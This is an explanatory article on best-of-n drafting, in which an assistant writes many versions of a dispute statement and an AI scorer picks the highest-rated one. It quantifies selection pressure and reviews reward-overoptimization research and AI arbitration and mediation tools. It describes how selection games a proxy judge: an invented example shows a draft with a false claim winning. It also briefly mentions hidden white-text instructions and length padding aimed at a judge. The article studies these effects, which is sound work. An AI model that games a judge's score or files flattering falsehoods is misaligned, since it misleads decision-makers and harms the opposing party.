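# Best-of-n drafting against an AI judge: how much selection a writing assistant applies, and when it becomes gaming

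## What is best-of-n drafting against a proxy judge?

In best-of-n drafting, a language model independently writes n versions of a text that someone else will evaluate, a scoring model rates each one, and the writer keeps the version with the highest rating. Engineers use the same procedure to get better answers from a model without retraining it, since its answers to the same request vary in quality. But when the text is addressed to a decision-maker and the scoring model resembles that decision-maker, the writer is testing the versions on a stand-in for the decision-maker and submitting the one that scores best.

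Claimants in small disputes, job applicants, and researchers whose papers will go through AI-assisted peer review can all do this. They are all parties in the sense used here, because they submit a text and want a favourable decision on it.

### A tenant's deposit claim

A tenant moves out of a flat, and the landlord keeps the $1,800 deposit, citing damage. They agree to use an AI mediator, a language model that reads each side's account and proposes a settlement. The tenant's writing assistant drafts n versions of the tenant's statement from the same facts. A model similar to the mediator scores each version for how convincing a mediator would find it, and the tenant files the one with the highest score.

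The proxy judge is the model that scores the drafts. It stands in for the actual judge, the model or person that decides on the statement after the tenant files it. A mediator cannot impose an outcome, so "decides" here means choosing a figure to propose. True quality is how accurate, relevant and soundly argued the statement is, and the score should track it. A held-out judge plays no part in choosing the draft, so it is useful for checking whether a higher score reflects a better text.

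The notation here is close to that of *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026). Let x be the case and y₁, …, yₙ the drafts, each an independent sample of what the assistant would normally write about x. Let R̂(x, y) be the proxy judge's score for a draft and R(x, y) its true quality. The party files the draft with the largest R̂. This rule doesn't use R, so quality improves only to the extent that drafts with a high R̂ also tend to have a high R.

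Some invented numbers for n = 4 show how the two judges can disagree. The held-out judge is a housing adviser who has seen the move-out photographs, which show a stained carpet. The proxy judge has seen only the drafts.

| Draft | How it differs | Proxy judge | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dates and sums only | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| B | Dates, sums and the lease clause on deductions | 7.5 | 8.0 |
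| C | The content of B at twice the length | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| D | The argument of B, plus a claim that the tenant left the flat spotless | 8.6 | 5.0 |

The tenant files D, which contains a false claim that nobody asked for. Drafts vary in what they assert, and one of these four happened to overstate the case in a way that reads well. A tenant who had asked for a single draft might have received any of the four, but choosing by score made D certain. If the assistant had stopped after three drafts, the tenant would have filed C, which the adviser rates about the same as the average of A, B and C. Researchers have found that true quality can rise and then fall over much larger numbers of drafts, though it does not always do so.

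D was within the assistant's ordinary range. As Wahi points out, best-of-n can return only what the underlying model might have written anyway. The selection procedure can exploit the judge's weakness without any representation of that weakness, because it only has to keep the drafts that score high.

### What a scoring model measures

The proxy judge is usually either a reward model or a language-model judge. A reward model is a network that outputs a single number for a text. Developers typically build one by collecting people's preferences between pairs of answers and training the network to predict them. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that takes a text and grading instructions, often a rubric, and returns a score or verdict. The tenant's assistant would most likely use a language-model judge, since that requires only a prompt.

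Reward models and language-model judges both measure quality only indirectly. A reward model predicts what its human raters preferred, and raters can prefer a confident answer to a correct one. A language-model judge may have a rubric that covers accuracy, but it has to interpret the rubric, and it cannot check a statement against photographs it hasn't received. Wahi, following Wang and colleagues, describes this as compression, in which an evaluator represents a rich objective through a restricted signal. Errors can come from what the signal leaves out, such as the carpet, or from what the evaluator gets wrong, such as treating a stock legal phrase as valid reasoning.

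The proxy judge's errors cause trouble when they favour some drafts over others. If it instead gave every statement exactly one point too many, it would still rank the drafts correctly and the tenant would still file the best one. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

Wahi describes a production system in which a change to the standing prompt raised the share of outputs whose rationales passed a model judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not change. A judge's score can therefore rise sharply with no improvement on an independent measure of the task. The figures are little guide to how large the effect would be for a tenant, because the optimization here changed a prompt, whereas the tenant's assistant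 only picks among drafts.

That comparison required a second measurement of quality. True quality is an idealization that researchers approximate with independently written tests, expert review or another imperfect evaluator. Wahi asks that studies state what their independent check measures. This is sensible advice for reading the whole literature, because a held-out judge that makes the same mistakes as the proxy judge will show gains that are not real.

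### Other ways of working on a judge

Best-of-n drafting is easy to confuse with three other practices. The first is rewriting in a loop, where the assistant uses the judge's feedback on one version to write the next. In best-of-n drafting, the assistant writes every version without knowing any score. The second is hiding instructions to the judge where a human reader would never notice them, for example by using white type to tell the model to find in a party's favour. The third is deliberately exploiting a known bias, for instance by padding a statement because the judge tends to score longer texts higher.

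The tenant does none of this. The drafts are ordinary, and only the choice among them is tailored to the judge. A lawyer who writes two openings and asks a colleague which works better does much the same thing with n = 2, and hardly anyone would object.

Selection can still have the same effect as a deliberate trick. If the proxy judge overrates length, the longest of twenty ordinary drafts will tend to win even though nobody padded it. Wahi makes this point about scorers that reward length without adequately checking correctness, where training, selection and prompt changes can all end up favouring wordy output. So the difference between the tenant and someone who pads deliberately depends on what each knew and intended, and the filed text may not show that.

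### Where models read parties' submissions in 2026

Arbitration, in which a neutral third party issues a binding decision, already has a working AI judge. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large not-for-profit provider of arbitration and mediation, opened its AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. According to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the developers trained the system on the Association's own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Its standard therefore comes from past arbitrators' decisions, which stand in for the right answer as a reward model does.

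The service now takes commercial cases too, and both sides must opt in. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the steps. Each party submits a position statement with its evidence and legal authority. The model summarizes the material, and the parties check the summaries and make any needed corrections. The model then analyzes the key issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews both, revises them where necessary and issues the final award. The parties never see the issue analysis or the draft.

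A selected draft would enter this process as the position statement, and a model would be among its first readers. The actual judge is then both a model and a person, and a party cannot tell how much of the model's reading ends up in the award. How much of it should is legally unsettled. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes open questions about how much automation century-old US federal arbitration law permits. A Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance without obvious signs such as fabricated material.

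The Association also offers something close to a ready-made proxy judge. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which one side can use alone and which applies "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator". The user uploads both sides' claims, counterclaims, evidence and legal authority, corrects the model's list of issues, and receives a non-binding simulated decision with reasons. The Association's *Resolution Simulator* page lists testing strategies as one use and gives August as the launch month for commercial and construction cases.

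The Association carefully distinguishes between the two products. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* presents the simulator as a tool for planning, case assessment and settlement preparation. The Association does not market it for ranking drafts, and its output is a reasoned decision without a score. But if a contractor ran the same case through it five times with five versions of the position statement and filed the version that fared best, that would be best-of-n drafting. The proxy judge would be about as close to the actual one as a party could hope to find, although the simulator has the opponent's case only as the user presents it, and a real proceeding ends with a human arbitrator.

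The tenant's $1,800 dispute would more plausibly go to a service like Adri, an AI mediator from the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai. Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, based on an interview with the founder, Renee Jackson, says the company wants to serve everyday disputes that rarely reach a mediator, such as a withheld security deposit. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) gives a base price of $299 and describes the platform as best for two-party disputes under $25,000. Each party answers Adri's questions in a private chat and can upload a demand letter or mediation brief, which for the tenant would be the chosen draft. Adri summarizes each side's account, each party revises its own summary, and the two sides exchange them. Adri then makes the first settlement proposal, and the parties have up to 15 proposals over seven days to reach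 an agreement.

It is hard to say how much a well-chosen statement would help here. According to Mediation Magazine, Adri looks for overlap between the parties' interests and does not analyse the law or estimate who would win. A persuasive statement could therefore help only by influencing the terms Adri proposes. The questions and summaries also replace much of the tenant's own wording, which should reduce the advantage of polished prose. But Adri works only from the case file, a restriction meant to prevent invented facts. A claim that the flat was spotless would therefore be checked only against the landlord's account and documents, unless a human mediator supervising the case stepped in. Jackson's pilot programmes were only beginning to produce case data at the time of the interview, so most public information about Adri comes from the company itself.

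Mediation providers have asked for a feature that rates how strong a claim is in a given jurisdiction. Jackson is wary of building it, partly because language models tend to be overly optimistic about anyone's case. A tenant's assistant that scores drafts with such a model has the same problem.

Mediators also use models less formally. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a landlord-tenant dispute in which the human mediator, at an impasse, asked ChatGPT what figure to propose. It recommended $275,000. Without seeing the number, the parties agreed to accept it if their talks failed. They then settled by themselves at $270,000.

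Experiments on AI mediators have so far mostly tested how well they mediate. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) recruited 164 people to play the seller in a refund dispute, with GPT-4o as the buyer. Each dispute had either no mediator, an untrained human mediator or a mediator built on GPT-5. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones and suggested more trade-offs, but their advantage in finding deals that benefited both sides was only marginally significant. Participants typed short chat messages rather than submitting prepared statements, so the results don't show whether a carefully selected text would influence such a mediator.

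Tools for the parties also exist. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that predict judgments and simulate courtrooms and mediations, and it counts drafting motions and briefs among the core litigation tasks. Combining such systems would be enough to build an assistant that writes a statement many times and scores each version.

For the tenant's mediator, the first question is how much selection the assistant applies, since picking the best of a thousand drafts may affect the text very differently from picking the better of two. The second is when choosing among ordinary drafts becomes gaming, which means raising the judge's score without raising the quality it is meant to measure.

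## How much selection pressure does a writing assistant apply?

Selection pressure depends mostly on n, the number of drafts, and researchers measure it in two main ways. KL divergence measures how much the winning texts, as a group, differ from the texts the assistant normally writes. The expected top score measures how far the winner is expected to outscore an average draft. Researchers can calculate both before anyone judges the text, so neither measures whether the text got better. Improvement depends on how well the AI judge's score tracks quality among drafts for the same case.

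### KL divergence from an ordinary draft

Suppose the tenant's assistant wrote the deposit statement a million times, and a best-of-four rule then produced another million. Texts that score well with the proxy judge would turn up more often in the second collection. Take any text from that collection, divide its probability under the rule by its probability as an ordinary draft, and take the natural logarithm. KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the whole second collection. Writing π for the distribution of ordinary drafts and πₙ for the distribution of winners:

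KL(πₙ ‖ π) = average, over texts y drawn from πₙ, of log [πₙ(y) / π(y)]

The result is zero if the rule changes nothing. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If a party files a random draft from the top half of the score ranking, the result is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the draft comes from the top tenth, it is log 10, or 2.30 nats.

The standard formula for the selection pressure of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation replaces each draft's score with its rank u, the share of the assistant's possible drafts that score lower. An ordinary draft is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The winner ranks below u only if all n drafts do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of that density is log n + (n − 1) log u. For a winner, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the density averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

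Researchers commonly treated this formula as the exact KL divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. With many draws, best-of-n almost always returns the higher-scoring output. That output already had a probability of one half, so the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, while the formula grows without limit.

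The derivation goes wrong because it gives every draft its own rank, as if no text could come up twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) obtains the same bound from the data-processing inequality, the general principle that passing two distributions through the same process cannot make them easier to tell apart. Turning ranks into texts is such a process, and if several ranks lead to the same text, some of the difference between the distributions disappears.

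Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two independent drafts are identical. *Ask Again* (2026) gives a rough figure for that chance. It put the same questions repeatedly to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, collecting about 20,000 answers each from ChatGPT and Gemini, and found identical text in at most 0.062% of pairs. At that rate, the formula overstates the divergence by no more than 0.015 nats for four drafts and 0.3 for sixteen. For 64 drafts the guarantee is too weak to be useful, although it would be tighter for page-long statements, which should repeat even less often than a chatbot's answers to questions.

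Ties between scores matter more. If a fifth of the tenant's drafts share the judge's top score and the assistant picks among them at random, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 5, or 1.6 nats, even with a thousand drafts. Language-model judges often give round numbers, so ties are common, and someone who generates many drafts may apply much less selection than the formula gives.

An assistant can also apply more selection than its number of full drafts suggests by choosing one paragraph at a time. Suppose it writes four versions of the first paragraph, keeps the best, writes four continuations, and repeats this through the fifth paragraph. The ceilings for the five choices add up to 5 × 0.64, or about 3.2 nats. That matches the ceiling for choosing among 64 complete statements, but the assistant writes only four statements' worth of text. Beirami and colleagues note that such blockwise selection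 generally reaches a similar trade-off between score and KL divergence with an n ten times smaller. It requires a judge that can score unfinished text.

### The expected top score

The other measure is the expected top score, in standard deviations above the average draft. If the judge's scores for one case follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), this is the average of the highest of n random draws from that curve. It is 0.56 for two drafts and has to be computed numerically for larger n.

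| Drafts (n) | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Same KL as a random pick from the top | Expected top score (standard deviations) | Chance of outscoring one fresh draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 53% | 1.03 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16% | 1.77 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.2% | 2.34 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.27% | 3.24 | 99.9% |

The last column is n/(n + 1), which Beirami and colleagues prove is the highest win rate best-of-n can have against a single new draft. This is because if n + 1 drafts are equally likely to be the best, the chance that the best one is among the first n is n/(n + 1).

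Returns diminish quickly. Four drafts raise the expected score by about one standard deviation, while going from 64 drafts to 1,000 adds only 0.90 standard deviations more. Most of the available benefit therefore comes from the first dozen or two drafts. Generating hundreds more mainly adds texts that the assistant would very rarely write, in some cases because they are flawed.

### How much of the gain is quality?

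KL divergence alone puts only a weak limit on how much quality can change. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a standard inequality to show that the average improvement cannot exceed √(KL/2) times the full range of the quality scale. The same limit applies to a decline. The limit is 56% of the scale for four drafts, and for 64 it exceeds the full scale, so it doesn't rule out any change.

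A correlation gives a much sharper estimate. Suppose that score and true quality are jointly normal across drafts for one case, with correlation r. A draft that scores s standard deviations above average is then, on average, rs standard deviations above average in quality. The winner's expected score is the figure in the table, so:

expected gain in quality = r × expected top score

The value of r is the share of the possible quality gain that selection captures, so selection with a perfect judge (r = 1) captures all of it. At r = 0.27, selecting from four drafts improves quality by 0.28 standard deviations, and selecting from 64 improves it by 0.63.

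The rest of the selection goes into the judge's errors. The part of the score unrelated to quality rises by √(1 − r²) times the expected top score, which is 0.99 standard deviations with r = 0.27 and four drafts. The winning statement is therefore slightly better than average in quality but much higher on whatever else moves the judge, such as length, tone or a confident claim about a carpet. Under this model, more selection never lowers quality as long as r is positive. Researchers have found a turning point in some experiments, but the normal curve rules it out, so the formula is best read as a guide to modest amounts of selection.

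The value 0.27 comes from an actual judge, GPT-5, which Landesberg (2026) tested in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, with four candidate answers to each, all from Llama models. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote three of the answers, two with the same instructions and one with different instructions, and a larger model wrote the fourth. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores that came with the data.

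Choosing the answer that GPT-5 scored highest out of four captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider good enough for a judge.

The overall correlation was misleading because it mixed agreement about which prompts get good answers with agreement about which answers to the same prompt are better. Easy prompts get good answers from every model and hard prompts get poor ones, so a judge's scores can correlate with the reference scores even if the judge can't rank the answers to any one prompt. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores.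 After he subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.

The tenant is in the same position. All the drafts concern the same deposit, lease and carpet, so the assistant needs a judge that can tell which draft presents those facts best. The ability to tell a strong deposit claim from a hopeless one doesn't help here. A test set that includes obviously bad texts overstates how well a judge can compare similar drafts. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the gain captured rose to 67.2%, although the judge had not become any better at separating the similar answers.

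Landesberg tested five judges on the same 500 prompts and found that they differed a lot. The share of the gain each judge captured was close to its correlation within prompts, as the normal model predicts. Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 18.6% of the gain, while GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 and captured 69.4%. Landesberg suggests that best-of-four starts to be useful in practice at a correlation of about 0.4. A party using a current frontier model as proxy judge may well be above that, but these figures come from general chatbot questions, and the study did not include anyone arguing a case.

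A small pilot comes closest to what the tenant's assistant does. Landesberg drew four fresh answers from a single model for each of 24 prompts, had GPT-4.1-mini choose among them, and used GPT-5.2 as the reference. The judge's correlation with the reference was 0.70 overall and 0.29 within prompts, but its choices captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The normal model predicts about 29%, though 24 prompts are too few for a reliable estimate. Still, the pilot suggests that a judge with a high overall correlation may not improve a set of ordinary drafts.

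Ties explain part of the poor result in the main study. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, 67% of pairs tied, and the top answer almost always shared its score with another. When that happens, the assistant has to choose at random among the tied answers. Asking the judge which of two answers was better raised the captured share from 21.1% to 61.2% in a test with pairs. But in a stricter test that used every possible pair of four answers, direct comparison did worse than separate scores (12.3% against 26.2% with GPT-4.1-mini). Scoring each answer five times and averaging the results was simpler and cut ties at the top from 99% to 29%.

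Breaking ties by averaging five scores also applies more selection pressure. Averaging reduces random noise, so the choice of draft depends more on any systematic errors in the judge's scoring. For example, a judge that consistently overrates confident claims will do so in all five scores.

### How n finds rare flaws

Averages don't show what matters most in the tenant's example, the false claim that the flat was spotless. If a flattering falsehood appears in a share p of the assistant's drafts, the chance that none of n drafts contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

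| Drafts (n) | Falsehood in 1% of drafts | Falsehood in 0.1% of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 47% | 6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

These are the chances that at least one draft in the pool contains the falsehood, and also that the tenant files such a draft if the proxy judge always ranks it first. In that worst case, a falsehood that would appear in 1% of ordinary statements appears in almost half of the statements filed under best-of-64.

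A weaker preference has a smaller but still noticeable effect. If the falsehood adds one standard deviation to a draft's score, the share of filed statements that contain it rises from 1% to roughly 2% with four drafts and 7% with 64. The 2% and 7% figures are estimates from the normal model. If the judge recognizes the falsehood and ranks it last, selection helps the tenant, because the falsehood is filed only when every draft contains it.

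The upper bound on KL divergence is the same in all three cases, 3.17 nats for 64 drafts. Wahi notes that distance from the starting distribution does not determine how vulnerable a method is. A large shift can favor drafts that the judge scores accurately, while a small one can concentrate on drafts close to the ordinary ones that the judge scores wrongly. The risk from a rare flaw depends on how often the assistant produces it, how many drafts it writes, and how the judge scores the flaw.

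This also means that a party can learn little about the risk at large n from a few test drafts. If a falsehood occurs in one draft in a hundred, someone who reads ten drafts has a 90% chance of missing it, but a few hundred drafts given to the scoring model will very likely include it.

### How people use writing assistants

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users and that writing is among its leading uses. At work, people are more than twice as likely as elsewhere to ask for a finished output instead of information. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a report on OpenAI's 2025 usage study, writing made up 28.1% of conversations. None of these figures shows how many versions people ask for before they use one.

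Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the closest figure to a regeneration rate in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They had GPT-4o classify the messages in WildChat-1M, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users repeated a request unchanged in 4.77% of messages and tried again with feedback or a clarification in 26.51%. First requests made up 27.07%, so there was roughly one unchanged repeat for every six conversations. The conversations predate 2025 and cover every kind of task, and counting repeated messages may miss people who press a button instead. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes such a button, with options to try again, add details or make the answer more concise.

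Users give feedback far more often than they ask for a plain second attempt, but feedback leads to repeated rewriting, not best-of-n drafting. More recently, Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found that 85.7% of 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026 built on earlier output. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out everyone who took the first answer and left. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes users who steer and refine a text over several turns.

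Smaller studies suggest that many people take the first answer or something close to it. In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025), 39 of 77 students sent ChatGPT at most two queries, and the most active student sent 27. These queries included requests for ideas and comments as well as text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed security analysts whose AI system drafted incident tickets. The analysts restarted the system on 14 of 108 tickets. When they sent no message after the opening request, they kept a median of 97.3% of the draft.

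None of these studies counted independent drafts directly, but I estimate that ordinary chatbot writing involves one draft (n = 1), and that a dissatisfied user who regenerates gets two or three. With three drafts, the KL divergence is at most 0.43 nats, and the expected top score is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

Even that overstates the pressure on the judge's score, because the user chooses by reading the drafts. By the same correlation formula, if the tenant's ranking of the drafts had a correlation of 0.5 with the mediator's (an invented figure), picking the favourite of three would raise the mediator's score by about 0.42 standard deviations. The tenant also knows the state of the carpet and can reject the draft that describes the flat as spotless, which the proxy judge cannot do.

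It is less certain that the tenant would bother to check. Anthropic found that in conversations that produced code, documents or other finished outputs, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context. Anthropic acknowledges that they may have checked elsewhere. But a polished legal statement is the kind of text people are tempted to accept as it stands.

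The table below places these practices on the two scales. The numbers of drafts are estimates, and the KL figures are upper bounds except in the first row.

| Practice | Drafts | KL divergence (nats) | Expected top score (standard deviations) | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, filed as written | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| A few regenerations | 2–3 | 0.19–0.43 | 0.56–0.85 | The user, by reading |
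| Drafts scored by a model | 4–64 | 0.64–3.17 | 1.03–2.34 | The proxy judge |
| An agent that writes hundreds | 200–1,000 | 4.30–5.91 | 2.75–3.24 | The proxy judge |

A product could also write several candidates in parallel, score them and show the user only the winner. It would belong in the third row even though the user believes no selection took place. Neither the user nor the mediator could tell from the text how many candidates there were. Public figures on how often writing products do this appear to be lacking, which is the largest gap in the estimate.

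The jump from the second row to the third happens when a model, rather than the tenant, reads the statements. At 600 words each, 64 statements total 38,400 words and take about two and a half hours to read at a normal pace. Few tenants would do that for $1,800, and even fewer could keep a consistent ranking in their heads. With a scoring model, the only remaining limit is the cost of computing.

### What 64 drafts cost

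Providers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. If the tenant's facts and lease take 2,000 tokens and each statement takes 800, writing 64 statements uses about 179,000 tokens when the assistant rereads the facts every time. Landesberg's totals work out to about 500 tokens per scoring call with GPT-4.1-mini and 1,100 with GPT-5. At 1,300 tokens per call, to allow for a longer statement and a rubric, scoring all 64 statements adds about 83,000 tokens.

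The total is around 260,000 tokens. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, 64 scored drafts would cost $2.60, and a thousand would cost about $41. At $1 per million, they would cost 26 cents and about $4. These are rough estimates, since actual prices vary with the model and usually differ for reading and writing, but they are small compared with the deposit and the mediator Adri's base price of $299.

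Scoring each draft five times to get a better score would bring the total for 64 drafts to about 600,000 tokens. Landesberg simulated a version in which the judge rescored only the two leading answers, and only when they were close. It kept 87% of the benefit in accuracy for 23% of the additional cost. Comparing every pair of drafts takes six comparisons for four drafts but 2,016 for 64, and judging would then use far more tokens than writing.

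Cost is therefore unlikely to keep n low in a dispute over a few hundred dollars or more. At present, n is probably low because most people use a chat window, which produces one answer at a time, and have no reason to think about generating several and picking the best. An assistant with a "find the strongest version" button would change that immediately.

### The selection inside a single draft

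The zero nats in the first row of the table are measured relative to the assistant's ordinary drafts. Those drafts come from a model that its developers have already trained to produce answers people rate highly. Some developers used best-of-n for this training. Beirami and colleagues cite Llama 2, whose developers fine-tuned it on answers picked by best-of-n, and research on training models to write directly what best-of-n would have picked.

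In one example of such training, Jin and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each request from a small Llama model, scored them with a reward model that also took account of the user's earlier preferences, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They then trained the Llama model to make the high-scoring answer more likely and the low-scoring one less likely. Selection among 64 answers has therefore shaped how the finished model writes, even though its user sees only one.

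Suppose a model has learned to reproduce best-of-64 exactly, and a party then takes the best of four drafts under the same scorer. Each draft is already the best of 64, so the winner is the best of 256. Measured from the original model, the KL ceiling is 4.55 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-four alone. Real training is never this exact, and the raters or reward models behind a commercial assistant use different criteria from a mediator's. But the criteria overlap, probably including a preference for fluent, confident and well-organized prose. To that extent, the tenant's first draft has already been selected before the tenant asks for a second.

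Earlier selection also leaves less for the party to gain, because the trained model's drafts are more alike. In the idealized case, going from best-of-64 to best-of-256 raises the expected score from 2.34 to about 2.8 standard deviations on the original scale. That is a gain of roughly half a standard deviation, compared with 1.03 for the first four drafts from the untrained model.

The similarity of the drafts matters because every gain in this section is a multiple of the spread in their ratings. If a held-out judge's ratings of the tenant's statements had a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, then with a correlation of 0.27, the best of 64 would be better than an average draft by 0.27 × 2.34 × 0.3, or about 0.2 points. If the standard deviation were 1.2 points, the gain would be about 0.8. Experiments on persuasive writing find smaller gains from selecting among the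 replies of frontier models.

KL divergence does not measure this difference. Sixty-four paraphrases of one argument are 64 different texts, so the formula still gives about 3.17 nats. But if the paraphrases all make the same claims, choosing among them has no effect on which claims the statement makes. The rarity of identical answers in *Ask Again* therefore shows that the formula is accurate for a text's wording, but it doesn't show how much the content varied between the texts being compared.

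An assistant can get a wider range of drafts by varying the request. It might ask for one statement that relies on the lease, another that relies on the dates and a third that appeals to fairness, or send the facts to several models. The security analysts did something like this by hand when they changed the system's standing instructions on nine of the 14 tickets they restarted. Varying the requests makes selection more powerful for the same n. It also weakens the claim that the party merely chose among ordinary drafts, since someone had to decide which variations to try.

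## What happened to quality when researchers raised the number of drafts?

In the experiment that established the effect, true quality rose at first and then fell, while the proxy judge's score kept rising. Later studies found the same pattern with other models. They also found that with many judges quality never fell within the range tested, and with a few it fell from the second draft on. How soon quality starts to fall depends mainly on the judge.

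### A model in place of human raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how hard one can select for a reward model's score before real quality suffers. Human raters would have been too expensive, because the study needed verdicts on the winning answers at many values of n and for many reward models, with enough at each point to detect small differences. Instead, they used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its score as true quality.

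The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network and a rough measure of its size. A version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. The gold model then compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained proxy judges on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies were all smaller than the gold model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each proxy picked the answer it scored highest out of n, and the gold model then scored that answer.

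In the tenant's case, the assistant's scoring model corresponds to the proxy and the housing adviser to the gold model. The proxies in the experiment had an advantage over the assistant's scoring model because they were trained directly on the gold model's verdicts, while the scoring model wasn't trained on the adviser's opinions.

One example of the selection in the experiment used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with 12 million parameters.

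| Drafts (n) | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

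The proxy picked the right answer from ten drafts but a worse one from thirty. Gao and colleagues caution that single questions are much noisier than the averages, and in this example the gold score recovers at the end. The gold model also rates the pothole above the sponge, so it is an imperfect measure of quality.

### The curve

Averaged over many instructions, the gold score followed a simple formula. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, calculated from n with the standard formula. Then:

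R = d(α − βd)

R is the winner's average gold score minus the average for an unselected answer. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast that rise slows and reverses. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

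Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and report that the formula predicted the results accurately. This makes it more credible than a formula fitted to data already collected. They could not find an equally good formula for the proxy's own score, which rose roughly in proportion to d.

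The α term closely matches the correlation formula for the expected gain in quality. The expected top score is about 1.3 times d for every n from 2 to 1,000, so if score and quality have a correlation of r, expected quality rises in a straight line with d, with a slope α of about 1.3r. The formula has no equivalent of β, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

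### A worked example

Suppose two proxy judges both have α = 1, but the stronger has β = 0.25 and the weaker has β = 0.5. These coefficients are invented.

| Drafts (n) | d | Gain with β = 0.25 | Gain with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

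With the better judge, quality peaks near 147 drafts, but 16 drafts bring 90% of the benefit. Anything from about 17 to 2,800 drafts gives a result within 10% of the best, so a tenant with this judge would lose little by stopping early or going past the peak.

With the weaker judge, quality peaks at about six drafts, and the gain is half as large as with the stronger judge. An assistant that scored 64 drafts would lose more than 60% of that gain, and one that scored 147 would lose all of it. The judge's top choice from a thousand drafts would be clearly worse than a statement the tenant had filed without any selection.

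A judge can also be weak because its α is low. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the reference scores, which corresponds to an α of about 0.35. If such a judge also had β = 0.25, quality would peak after about three drafts, with a gain of only 0.12. Landesberg did not measure anything like β, and it could be close to zero, so this example is an illustration, not an estimate for GPT-5.

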